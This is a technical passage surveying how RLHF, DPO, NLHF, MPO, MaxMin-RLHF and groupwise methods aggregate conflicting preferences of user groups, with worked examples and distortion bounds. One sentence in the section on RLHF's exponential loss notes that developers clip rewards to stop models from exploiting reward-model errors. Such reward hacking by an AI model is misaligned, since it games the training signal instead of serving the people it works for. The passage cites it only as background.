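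When nothing is known about a user, the probability that they belong to each group should be that group's share of users, which may differ from its share of the training data. In the summary example, this gives the single policy from the table above, with an expected regret of 0.895.

Asking the user one question can reduce that regret a lot. As calculated earlier, a user who picks a long summary over a short one has a 65% chance of belonging to A and a 33% chance of belonging to C. The best policy for this user has an expected regret of 0.37, and by symmetry the same is true for a user who picks the short summary. Treating the user as certainly in A would give 0.45, because it ignores the 33% chance that the user belongs to C.

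After three such questions on similar prompts, the expected regret falls to 0.15. That is lower than the 0.267 from two policies with every user correctly assigned, because the policy can adjust to any mixture of the three groups. The calculation assumes that the developer knows what each group wants and that the user's preference is the same across prompts. With Barreto and colleagues' method, the developer doesn't need to know the groups in advance, but estimating each new user's weights took 10 to 30 comparisons from that user.

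## Choosing a rule for a single policy

Training several policies or questioning each user is often impractical, and a developer who must give everyone the same policy needs a rule for trading the groups' interests against each other. Researchers have proposed rules with very different motivations, but three of the main ones have the same mathematical form. Each returns a weighted geometric mean of the group optima,

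π(y) ∝ Π_u π_u(y)^(λ_u),

with weights λ_u that add up to 1. This is also the policy that maximises the weighted average reward Σ_u λ_u·r_u under the KL penalty. The rules differ only in how they choose the weights, and in the summary example at β = 1 they choose very differently.

| Rule | Weights on A, B, C | Short, medium, long | Regret of A | Regret of B | Regret of C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
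| Average reward | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.37, 0.26, 0.37 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Highest minimum reward | 0, 0, 1 | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0 | 1.11 |
| Lowest maximum regret | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.42, 0.16, 0.42 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.38 | 0.93 |

The average-reward rule weights each group by its share of the people the model will serve. The developer can train a policy under this rule by using a separate reward model for each group and averaging their rewards with these weights. This requires knowing or inferring which group each label came from and what share of users each group makes up.

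### Protecting the worst-off group

A policy can score well on average and still do very badly for one group. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore borrow from social choice theory the egalitarian principle that society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. Their two-stage method, MaxMin-RLHF, looks for the policy that maximizes the lowest F_u(π) among the groups.

The first stage infers the groups from annotator identifiers much as EM-DPO does, except that it trains reward models instead of policies and assigns each person entirely to the model that best predicts their choices. In the second stage, the algorithm measures each group's reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise the lowest one. It then repeats these steps, since the worst-off group may have changed.

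In the summary example, group C is the worst off under any policy, because its reward for every length is no higher than A's or B's. Every update therefore uses C's reward model, and training ends at C's optimum, even though C has the mildest preferences and was already the best served. Groups A and B each end with a regret of 1.67, more than they had before any preference training.

This result depends on the absolute level of each group's rewards, which is arbitrary because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Adding 2 to all of C's rewards would not change any choice made by members of C, but it would make A and B the worst-off groups instead of C. The highest-minimum policy would then become (0.42, 0.16, 0.42), which gives C's favourite summary about a quarter as often as before.

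Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, point out that a max-min rule can ignore all but one group for this reason, and that developers therefore normalise the rewards first. (This is a different team from the one behind P-GRPO.) Some earlier work subtracts each group's lowest reward, and some subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The choice matters as much as the labels do:

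| What counts as zero for each group | Highest-minimum policy (short, medium, long) |
|---|---|
| Its lowest reward | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 |
| Its average reward under the reference policy | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Its penalised reward at its own optimum | 0.42, 0.16, 0.42 |

In the middle row, the best policy is the untrained reference. Relative to their averages, A and B gain exactly what C loses from any move away from medium summaries, so any departure from the reference leaves at least one group below its average. Dividing by the standard deviation as well gives the same policy.

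With the zero point in the last row, a group's normalised reward is F_u(π) − F_u(π_u), the negative of its regret, so the highest-minimum rule becomes the lowest-maximum-regret rule. The arbitrary constants also cancel. For example, adding 2 to C's rewards raises F_C(π) and F_C(π_C) by the same amount, so C's regret doesn't change.

Chidambaram and colleagues use a regret rule to merge the policies that EM-DPO trains for each inferred group. They define regret slightly differently, as the loss of reward before any KL penalty, and then add one penalty for the merged policy. The two definitions can lead to different policies because the groups' optima carry different penalties, but they lead to the same policy in the summary example, where the reward losses are 1.95 for A and B and 0.42 for C. A developer can compute these losses from the trained policies' log-probabilities, without reward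 models.

The exact calculation requires sampling from the merged policy continually while keeping all the group policies in memory, so they use a lighter algorithm:

1. Start with equal weights on the groups and a copy of the reference policy.
2. Weight each annotator's labels by the current weights of the groups that the annotator probably belongs to, and run DPO on a few batches.
3. Compute each group's regret under the new policy.
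4. Give groups with higher regret exponentially more weight, and return to step 2.

Running DPO on the labels of several groups has the same problem as pooling their comparisons, because it fits the average of the groups' choice rates instead of the average of their rewards. Even if the algorithm finds the right weights, half on A and half on B, DPO converges to (0.38, 0.24, 0.38) instead of (0.42, 0.16, 0.42). The regret of A and B is then 1.23, which is close to the lowest possible 1.20 but also to the 1.24 from simply averaging the rewards.

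### Mixing policies that are already trained

MPO avoids this problem by working directly on the policies. The developer first trains one policy for each group or objective, using RLHF or DPO with the same reference policy and β for all of them. Wang and colleagues prove that the max-min policy for their normalised rewards is a weighted geometric mean of these policies, so the developer then only has to find the weights.

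The proof uses a minimax theorem to swap the order of the two optimisations. Instead of finding the best policy for the worst-off group, we can find the weights for which the best policy on weighted average has the highest average regret. For fixed weights, that policy is the geometric mean, and its average regret is −β·log G, where G = Σ_y Π_u π_u(y)^(λ_u). The weights we want therefore minimise G, which puts the emphasis on the groups that are hardest to reconcile. In the summary example, equal weights give an average regret of 0.895. Weights of ½, ½ and 0 give 1.20, which is the highest average regret for any weights and also the lowest maximum regret.

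To find the weights for a language model, MPO samples a prompt, draws several responses from the reference policy, estimates how log G would change with each weight, and reduces the weights whose increase would raise it. Because the responses come from the reference policy, the estimate must divide each policy's probability by the reference probability. The derivation includes this division, but the printed algorithm omits it. A developer who has already chosen the weights doesn't need this procedure.

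Wang and colleagues tested MPO on Qwen 2.5-7B with three objectives. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the answers against those of the reference model.

| Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPO, β = 0.5 | 54.9% | 53.1% | 57.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF, β = 0.5 | 46.1% | 53.8% | 54.8% |
| MPO, β = 0.1 | 46.3% | 53.1% | 54.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF, β = 0.1 | 44.6% | 56.1% | 51.4% |

MPO had the higher minimum in both settings, though at β = 0.1 its answers were less helpful than the reference model's. The MaxMin-RLHF runs used rewards normalised by mean and standard deviation, which can change which policy is best, as the middle row of the earlier table shows, so the two methods may not have had the same target. The three objectives are qualities that one person might want together, so the test provides little evidence about groups who want opposite things. With the weaker penalty, humour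 received a weight close to zero because the policy trained for harmlessness was already funny enough.

Finding the weights took about 2.5 GPU-hours, compared with about 10 for a reinforcement learning run with combined rewards. The 2.5 GPU-hours don't include training the separate policies. All of these policies must also run whenever the mixture generates a response, which multiplies the memory needed.

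The geometric mean is also difficult to use for writing text because it applies to whole responses, while a language model writes one token at a time. Suppose that two policies each begin with X or Y with equal probability. After X, their continuations have the same probabilities. After Y, one policy chooses between two endings with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the other with 0.1 and 0.9. Taking the geometric mean of whole responses with equal weights gives X a probability of 0.625. Averaging the log-probabilities token by token gives it 0.5, because both policies assign the same probabilities to the first token. The token-by-token method therefore begins too many responses with tokens whose continuations divide the groups.

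### What the preference data can settle

Shirali and colleagues argue that the average has a special status. Their Proposition 3.1 considers rules that combine the groups' rewards for each response into one number, f(r_A(y), r_B(y), r_C(y)). Each group's rewards include an arbitrary constant. For the final policy to depend on the data and not on these constants, changing them must not change the difference between two responses' combined rewards. Changes in the groups' rewards must then have additive effects on f. Given a mild condition such as continuity, f must be affine (a weighted sum of the groups' rewards plus a constant).

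The proposition as stated requires only the same ordering of responses, and its conclusion is slightly too strong for that requirement. The cube of the average reward isn't affine, but it always ranks responses the same way as the average. But it would not produce the same policy after a shift, so the conclusion holds if the proposition requires the same policy instead.

This rules out taking the minimum of the groups' rewards for each response. It also rules out Nash welfare, the product of their rewards, which Halpern and colleagues give as an example of a more egalitarian goal. In their illustration, one response is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but the products are 4 and 3, so Nash welfare favours the first response. If 2 is added to every reward of the people who valued the second response at 1, the products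 become 8 and 9. Nash welfare then favours the second response, although nobody's choices have changed.

The proposition doesn't rule out the lowest-maximum-regret rule, because f takes only the rewards for one response at a time, while a group's regret depends on its optimum and therefore on its rewards for all responses. Shirali and colleagues note that Borda count falls outside the proposition for a similar reason. So the preference data can determine both the average-reward policy and the lowest-maximum-regret policy, and the developer still has to choose between them.

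Even if the rule is a weighted sum, the proposition does not determine the weights. Shirali and colleagues say that unequal weights need strong justification, but they also call the choice of aggregation a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. That seems right, and the choice can have large effects. Suppose that group C made up 98% of the users and A and B 1% each. The average-reward policy would almost match C's optimum, leaving A and B with a regret of 1.65. The lowest-maximum-regret policy does not depend on group sizes, so it would still be (0.42, 0.16, 0.42). Compared with the average-reward policy, it would lower regret by 0.44 for 2% of users and raise it by 0.38 for everyone else, increasing the average from 0.03 to 0.40. Someone might accept this increase if A and B were patients who could not follow the medium summary,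 but hardly if they merely had strong tastes, even though the reward functions are the same in both cases.

### Whether the average needs comparable rewards

Critics usually object that max-min rules compare levels of satisfaction between people, which assumes we can know that C at 0.5 is worse off than A at 1.7. The average-reward rule compares differences instead. Like regret rules, it assumes that a one-point improvement is worth the same to a member of A as to a member of C. It doesn't compare levels, because adding a constant to one group's rewards doesn't change which policy it selects.

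In the Bradley–Terry model, the unit is one point, defined as the difference at which a person picks the better response 73% of the time. This measures how consistently people choose, which may not be how much they care. Someone can be perfectly consistent about a trivial spelling preference but hesitate over an important medical question.

The choice of unit can reverse the result. Suppose the developer rescales each group's rewards so that its favourite length is worth 1 and its least favourite 0, on the principle that each group's full range of satisfaction counts equally. A's rewards become 0, 0.25 and 1, B's become 1, 0.25 and 0, and C's stay at 0, 1 and 0. Medium, which had the lowest average under the Bradley–Terry unit, now has the highest, at 0.50 against 0.33 for the others.

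Proposition 3.1 assumes that the groups' rewards share a known unit. If each group's rewards could also be multiplied by an unknown positive number, the same reasoning would rule out every weighted sum except those that follow a single group. Whenever two groups had weight and disagreed about a pair, enlarging one group's rewards enough would reverse the ranking. The average-reward rule therefore also needs rewards to be comparable between people, though it needs less comparability than max-min does. Collecting more comparisons cannot establish that comparability. A developer who uses the average has to justify the unit, and should at least check whether a different one changes the ranking.

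### Representing people in proportion to their numbers

A rule can avoid comparing rewards by using only the order in which each person ranks the responses. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, aim to return each response with a probability close to the share of people who rank it first. Their method uses anonymous comparisons, which are not enough to determine that share exactly but do limit it. Anyone who ranks a response first will choose it over every alternative, so the share can't exceed the response's lowest win rate in head-to-head comparisons, which the paper calls u. The rule gives each response a probability proportional to its u.

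In the earlier example of five people and three colours, two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Blue's worst pairwise result is 60%, red's is 40% and green's is zero. The rule therefore returns blue 60% of the time and red 40%, which exactly matches the shares of first choices. Pooled training puts red ahead instead. With more responses in contention the match is less exact, but a response's probability is always at least its share of first choices divided by the sum of the u values.

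Kim and colleagues also prove that a group with a share w of the population can raise the probability of its favourite to at most (1 + w)/2 by misreporting its preferences. For a group with a third of the people, that limit is two thirds. But the rule won't always pick a response that a majority prefers to each alternative. No rule can always pick such a response and also guarantee every group some representation.

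They tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. It beat random recommendations 60% of the time, compared with 78% for both RLHF and Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to do at least as well as any other in head-to-head comparisons. But those two methods gave some people's first choice no chance of being recommended, while the proportional rule recommended every film with a probability of at least 49% of the share of people who ranked it first. In tests with a language model of 1.5 billion parameters, the difference mostly disappeared. The corresponding figures were 54% for the proportional rule and 52% for DPO on one pair of groups, 14% for both on another, and 75% and 80% on a third.

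In the summary example, the rule gives about (0.33, 0.34, 0.33). Each length is the favourite of a third of the people, so this is almost exactly proportional. The regrets are 1.30, 1.30 and 0.12, the same as with no preference training, because representing everyone's first choice proportionally doesn't guarantee anyone much of what they want.

The rule assumes that people choose consistently. If everyone belonged to group C, whose members pick medium only 73% of the time, the rule would return medium 58% of the time, even though it was everyone's favourite. Its results also depend on what counts as a separate response. Adding an equally good paraphrase of the medium summary would raise the total probability of medium summaries from 0.34 to 0.50.

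### Three meanings of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three things that people may want from a model that serves a diverse population. It could match the population's own distribution of responses, it could adopt a particular group's perspective when asked, or it could present the range of reasonable answers in one response. They call these distributional, steerable and Overton pluralism. (The Overton window is the range of views that a society considers acceptable.)

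To match the distribution, the policy should be the arithmetic mixture of the groups, (0.39, 0.22, 0.39) in the summary example, because it best predicts what a randomly chosen person would write. The geometric mean is the better choice for maximizing average reward because, as shown earlier, regret comes mainly from outputs that a group rarely wants.

The arithmetic mixture and the geometric mean are close in the summary example, but they can differ more. Suppose that one group's optimum is (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) and an equally large group's is (0.01, 0.495, 0.495). The arithmetic mixture is (0.25, 0.50, 0.25), so a quarter of the time each group gets a response that its own optimum would give only 1% of the time. The geometric mean is (0.11, 0.78, 0.11), which moves more than half of the probability on the first and third responses to the second, which both groups accept. With β = 1, this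 lowers each group's regret from 0.65 to 0.45.

A researcher simulating an opinion survey should want the arithmetic mixture, since the geometric mean would understate how much people disagree. A developer of an assistant usually has more reason to want the geometric mean. Shirali and colleagues warn against treating a trained policy as a description of what the population thinks, even when the aggregation is appropriate and the estimates are good. For example, an average-reward policy that returns a long summary 37% of the time doesn't show that 37% of people want one.

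Steerable pluralism avoids the compromise for users who reveal their group. With MPO's geometric mean, the developer can provide it without further training by changing the weights for each user. For other users, the developer still needs one of the rules above as a default.

Presenting several views adds a response that the groups did not have before. For example, a fourth summary could open with two sentences and continue with a full account. If A and B each value it at 3 and C values it at 1, and the reference policy gives all four responses equal probability, the average-reward policy returns this combined summary half the time. Regret falls from 1.24 to 0.76 for A and B and from 0.20 to 0.14 for C. Average reward before any penalty also rises, from 1.74 to 2.37 for A and B and from 0.26 to 0.63 for C.

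If a policy returns response z as often as the reference does, shifting a little more probability to z lowers group u's regret exactly when r_u(z) is greater than F_u(π), the group's current penalised reward. This must hold for every group if everyone's regret is to fall, so a combined response has to give each group most of what it wants. A midpoint between their preferences is not enough. If A and B valued the combined summary at only 1, as they do the medium one, adding it would lower their average reward to 1.58.

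This approach suits summaries because a reader who wants a short one can stop after two sentences. It doesn't work for many other disagreements. If one group wants the model to answer a dangerous question and another wants it to refuse, a response that presents both positions and includes the answer does not satisfy the second group at all.

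## How much average welfare each training method can lose

The rules in the previous section mostly rely on knowing each group's rewards. A developer with only anonymous comparisons can't determine which policy has the highest average reward, but can ask how far below that maximum a training method might fall. Voting theorists measure this shortfall with distortion. Dai and Fleisig (2024) suggested applying distortion to preference training in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, but thought redefining it for that setting was not straightforward. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang defined it in *Distortion of AI Alignment*.

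### What distortion measures

Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and chooses y₂ over y₁ with probability σ(s·(u(y₂) − u(y₁))). The choice sharpness, s, sets how strongly choices depend on differences in utility. This is the same Bradley–Terry model as before, with rewards equal to s times utility. In the summary example the rewards run from 0 to 4, so we can set s = 4 and divide the rewards by 4 to get utilities. Group A's utilities for short, medium and long are then 0, 0.25 and 1; group B's are 1, 0.25 and 0; and group C's are 0, 0.25 and 0.

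Let U(π) be the average utility that everyone gets from policy π, and let τ be the largest KL divergence from the reference policy that the developer allows. With unlimited data, the distortion of a training method is the largest possible value of

(highest U of any policy with KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ τ) / (U of the trained policy)

over all populations, reference policies and limits τ. A method with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of the best average utility.

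Developers usually penalise the KL divergence instead of limiting it, but this makes little difference. Gölz and colleagues show that a policy trained with a penalty is also the best one under a limit equal to its own divergence. An upper bound on distortion therefore still applies when the policy is compared with others that stay at least as close to the reference. This can be a weak standard, because in the summary example at β = 1, training on pooled comparisons hardly moves the policy from the reference, and it scores almost perfectly against other policies that hardly move.

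Distortion measures the worst case, so the typical loss may be much smaller. In the summary example without a KL limit, training on pooled comparisons leads to medium summaries, which achieve 75% of the best single policy's average utility, although the theory guarantees only 23% for this method at s = 4. Distortion also compares each method with the best single policy for everyone, so it doesn't include what the groups would gain from separate policies.

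The fixed scale from 0 to 1 matters because a ratio depends on where zero is. Adding 0.75 to all of group C's utilities would not change any of its choices, but it would raise the medium summary from 75% to 86% of the best average utility. The data would be the same in both cases, so the worst case has to cover both.

### The limit for any method that sees anonymous comparisons

If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee more than this fraction of the best average utility when there are many possible responses:

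(2/s)·(1 − e^(−s))/(1 + e^(−s)).

That is about 92% at s = 1, 39% at s = 5 and 20% at s = 10. The proof by Gölz and colleagues uses a population whose choices split evenly between any two responses. At s = 5, for example, 19.9% of people value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0. The rest value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses the special response and the majority chooses it 38% of the time, so overall the special response wins half of its comparisons. Comparisons between the other responses also split evenly, because everyone is indifferent between them.

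The special response has an average utility of 0.199, and each of the others has 0.080. The data are the same whichever response is special, so a method can only pick one at random. With 100 responses, it would get about 41% of the best average utility. A weaker majority preference, a smaller minority and more responses together lower this to 39%.

Two or more linked comparisons from each person could reveal the minority, because its members choose consistently, but only if the method uses those links. The same limit still applies to any rule that never favours a response that loses every head-to-head contest, including Borda and the method described next.

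### Nash learning and the maximal lottery

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) sets up a game between two policies that each respond to the same prompt. The first policy's score is the share of people who prefer its response minus the share who prefer the other one. The goal of training is a policy that no opponent within the KL limit can beat on average. Halpern and colleagues explain that, in practice, the policy approaches this equilibrium by training against opponents drawn from its own earlier versions.

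Without a KL limit, the result is the maximal lottery, a voting rule that Halpern and colleagues trace to Kreweras and Fishburn. If one response beats every other by a majority, the lottery always returns that response. Otherwise, it picks at random among several responses.

For example, suppose that 55% of people prefer a to b, 65% prefer b to c, and 60% prefer c to a. The winning margins are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. In a cycle of three, the lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin in the contest between the other two, so a gets 1/2, b gets 1/3 and c gets 1/6. We can check this by playing the lottery against each response:

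- against a: −0.1 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0
- against b: 0.1 × 1/2 − 0.3 × 1/6 = 0
- against c: −0.2 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.

Every response ties with the lottery, so no mixture of responses can beat it. But Borda ranks b first if all responses come up equally often, even though 55% of people prefer a to b.

NLHF guarantees exactly the fraction in the formula above, for every population, reference policy and KL limit. No method can guarantee more from anonymous comparisons. The proof takes only a few steps. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

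σ(s·(u − v)) − ½ ≤ (s/4)·u − (σ(s) − ½)·v.

This holds because the logistic curve is never steeper than ¼ and, between 0 and s, lies above the straight line joining its values at those two points. Averaging over people and responses turns the left-hand side into a win rate minus ½, and the right-hand side into a difference between average utilities. Now let the NLHF policy play the policy with the highest average utility. It wins at least half the time, so

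0 ≤ (s/4)·U(NLHF policy) − (σ(s) − ½)·U(best policy).

Rearranging gives the guaranteed fraction, 4·(σ(s) − ½)/s, which equals the formula above.

Gölz and colleagues suggest s ≈ 4.6 as a realistic value, assuming that people choose their least preferred response over their favourite 1% of the time. The guarantee is then 43% of the available welfare. They call this quite reasonable for a worst case, but a method could still lose more than half of that welfare.

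NLHF does no better than RLHF in the summary example. The medium summary narrowly beats both alternatives, so without a KL limit the maximal lottery always returns it, as RLHF does.

### Why RLHF and DPO can do worse

Without a KL limit, RLHF and DPO return the response with the highest Borda count. They guarantee a fraction of the optimal average welfare equal to the square of the fraction NLHF guarantees, because the proof has to use the inequality twice.

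| Method | s = 1 | s = 5 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLHF, with or without a KL limit | 92% | 39% | 20% |
| RLHF and DPO, no KL limit | 85% | 16% | 4% |

RLHF's true worst case may be better than the second row shows. For large s, RLHF achieves about 1/s of the optimal average welfare in the worst populations that Gölz and colleagues found, which is half of what NLHF guarantees.

With a KL limit, the loss can grow exponentially in s. The following example, with s = 10, fits the construction used for this result. Two people in every 10,000 value response b at 1 and responses a and c at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. The average utility is therefore about 0.1 for a and 0.0002 for b. Both almost always lose to c, but b beats c slightly more often (0.0245% of comparisons) than a does (0.0223%).

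If c appears in the comparisons more than about 21,000 times as often as a or b, these tiny win rates determine the fitted rewards. Response b then gets a higher reward than a, even though people choose a over b 73% of the time. Suppose the reference policy returns a and b equally often and practically never returns c. Suppose also that the KL limit is log 2, which is just enough to move all the probability to either a or b. RLHF then moves nearly all the probability to b and achieves about 1/500 of the best average utility. NLHF chooses a because it uses the direct comparison between a and b.

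In that example, the developer draws the two responses in each pair independently. Gölz and colleagues prove that if the choice of one response affects the choice of the other, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit at any value of s. They give a different example that shows how this can happen.

Suppose half of the people value three responses at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half value them all at 0. At s = 4.4, this population has the choice rates of 70%, 70% and 74.4% that failed the loop test earlier. Adding the log-odds of choosing the first response over the second to those of choosing the second over the third gives a total 0.63 higher than the log-odds of choosing the first over the third directly.

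The example now has a second worthless response, and the developer compares only three pairs: the first worthless response with the top response, the top with the middle, and the middle with the second worthless response. The first worthless response gets a fitted reward 0.63 higher than the second, although nobody values either. Eight such sets, linked end to end with new top and middle responses each time, put the first worthless response 5.0 above the last. If the developer compares the last one with a response that everyone values at 1, the valuable response gets a fitted reward only 4.4 higher, so it ranks below the first worthless response. If the reference policy returns almost only these two responses, RLHF will make the worthless one more likely.

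The sampled pairs form a chain with no closed loops, so a single reward function fits them perfectly and the loop test detects no problem. None of the pairs contains both of the responses the policy must choose between.

This result also matters for leaderboards. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often. The top-ranked model may therefore not be the most useful one for the average user.

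### Whether RLHF's exponential loss is a realistic risk

Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparisons come from the reference policy. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) answers this for RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme fitted rewards before the developer optimises the policy. This is close to current practice, since developers already clip or rescale rewards to discourage models from exploiting errors in the reward model (*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, 2025).

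Their bound depends on B, an upper bound on the log-ratio of a response's probability in the comparison data to that under the reference policy. In what they call a representative range of KL strengths, the worst-case distortion grows in proportion to s·B, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the comparison data and the reference policy have the same distribution, RLHF's distortion is at most a constant times s. NLHF's distortion is about s/2 for large s, so RLHF matches the best possible rate of growth, though perhaps with a worse constant.

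The two papers do not conflict. The exponential loss relies on a response that dominates the comparisons but has almost no probability under the reference policy. In the example with a, b and c, RLHF loses close to the full factor of 500 only if the reference probability of c is around e^(−1000), which makes B about 1,000. Oko and colleagues rule out this mismatch by assuming a small B, and they add clipping, which the earlier paper did not use.

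The paper's lay summary describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. For long responses, though, an extreme mismatch by this measure may be common. Suppose one model wrote the responses in the comparison data and another is the reference policy. If a response's log-probability differs between them by 0.1 per token, the difference over 500 tokens is 50. With s = 5 and B = 50, s·B is 250, too large for the bound to be reassuring. The real loss could be far smaller, because B is set by the most mismatched response and the distortion is set by the worst population.

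### A good average can hide a badly served group

Suppose 90% of people value response x at 1 and y at 0, and the other 10% value y at 1 and x at 0. NLHF always returns x, which gives the highest average utility of any single policy but leaves the minority with zero utility.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) aim to make the NLHF guarantee hold for every group on a list, using one comparison per person. If the groups don't overlap, the developer can run NLHF separately for each. But a person can be both over 60 and a nurse, and the policies for those two groups may differ. Training a separate policy for every combination of K groups could require 2^K policies, many trained on very little data.

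Groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF) keeps one policy and one weight for each group. A user gets a weighted mixture of the policies for all the groups they belong to. When that user compares two responses, the algorithm updates those groups' policies towards responses that beat the mixture, and gives more weight to groups whose policies would have done better than the mixture. The final policy is the average over all rounds of training.

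GLHF is designed to find a policy that no fixed policy under the same KL limit can beat by much in head-to-head comparisons within any group. By the same argument as for NLHF, each group then gets at least the guaranteed fraction of the utility that its own best fixed policy would provide, minus a sampling-error term. The max-min and regret rules instead focus on whichever group is worst off.

GLHF doesn't need the groups' sizes, anyone's utilities or the value of s, but the developer must choose the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to, both in training and when the model answers. It could therefore suit an assistant with user accounts but not a dataset of anonymous comparisons.

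The sampling error shrinks slowly as comparisons are added. Suppose the list has six groups, there are four possible responses, and the KL limit is 0.5. For a group with 10% of users, the theorem requires about a million comparisons on one prompt to guarantee with 95% confidence that no fixed policy wins more than 57% of the time within the group. The theory treats each prompt separately, while a real model could learn from similar prompts.

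A second theorem gives a stronger guarantee for groups whose members nearly agree. Let the residual be the average utility that members would get if each received their personal favourite, minus the average from the group's best fixed policy. Ignoring sampling error, the group loses at most

(1/f − 1)·residual,

where f is the guaranteed fraction from before. At s = 4, f is 48%. If the personal favourites would average 0.90 and the best fixed policy averages 0.85, the loss is at most 0.054, so the group gets at least 94% of its benchmark instead of 48%. This guarantee is stronger than the general one whenever the residual is less than f times the benchmark.

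The residual is zero if everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to return it every time. A tight limit can leave a large residual even when everyone agrees. For example, if the reference policy chooses equally among three responses, always returning one of them requires a KL limit of at least 1.10.

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They used the ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison per person in the training set. They then measured the distortion in each of six overlapping groups and took the worst value. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas.

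| Method | Worst group's distortion, coffee | Worst group's distortion, answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Uniform reference, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, NLHF raised average utility but left the worst-served group worse off than it was without training. GLHF's advantage over no training was small there, and it disappeared in a version with randomly chosen pairs and very inconsistent choices (s of 1 or less). In the second test, the large gap from the untrained policy came partly from two factually wrong answers, which any sensible training would avoid. Brodkey and colleagues chose some of the groups because their preferences differed from the average, so the gain for arbitrary groups would probably be smaller.

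### What a developer should change

A developer who uses RLHF or DPO should first check how the response pairs are sampled. Drawing both responses independently from the reference policy removes the mismatch behind the exponential loss, and it costs nothing extra if the developer is already collecting new labels. With RLHF, clipping the fitted rewards also brings training closer to the method that Oko and colleagues analysed. If pairs are chosen adaptively, for example by showing the current best response more often, the developer should check that annotators have made direct comparisons among the responses the policy is likely to return.

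If the comparisons already exist and came from other models, the developer could instead first fine-tune the reference policy on the responses in the dataset. This reduces B but also changes the benchmark, because distortion compares the trained policy only with policies near the same reference. Moving to a worse reference could therefore lower both the distortion and everyone's utility.

NLHF is the better choice when the developer can't fix the mismatch, because its guarantee holds however the pairs were sampled. But it needs enough comparisons of every pair, and the number required grows with the inverse square of the rarest response's sampling probability. It also needs a model that predicts choices between two responses, and the policy has to be trained against an opponent that keeps changing. Exact copies of a response don't affect the outcome, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies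 can, however close they are.

If people's choices are sharp and their preferences conflict, better sampling and NLHF may still leave a large loss, and the developer needs more information about who wants what. In the summary example without a KL limit, evenly sampled pairs, clipped rewards and NLHF all give everyone a medium summary, with an average utility of 0.25. If the developer knows each user's group, GLHF can give each group its favourite length and raise the average to 0.75.
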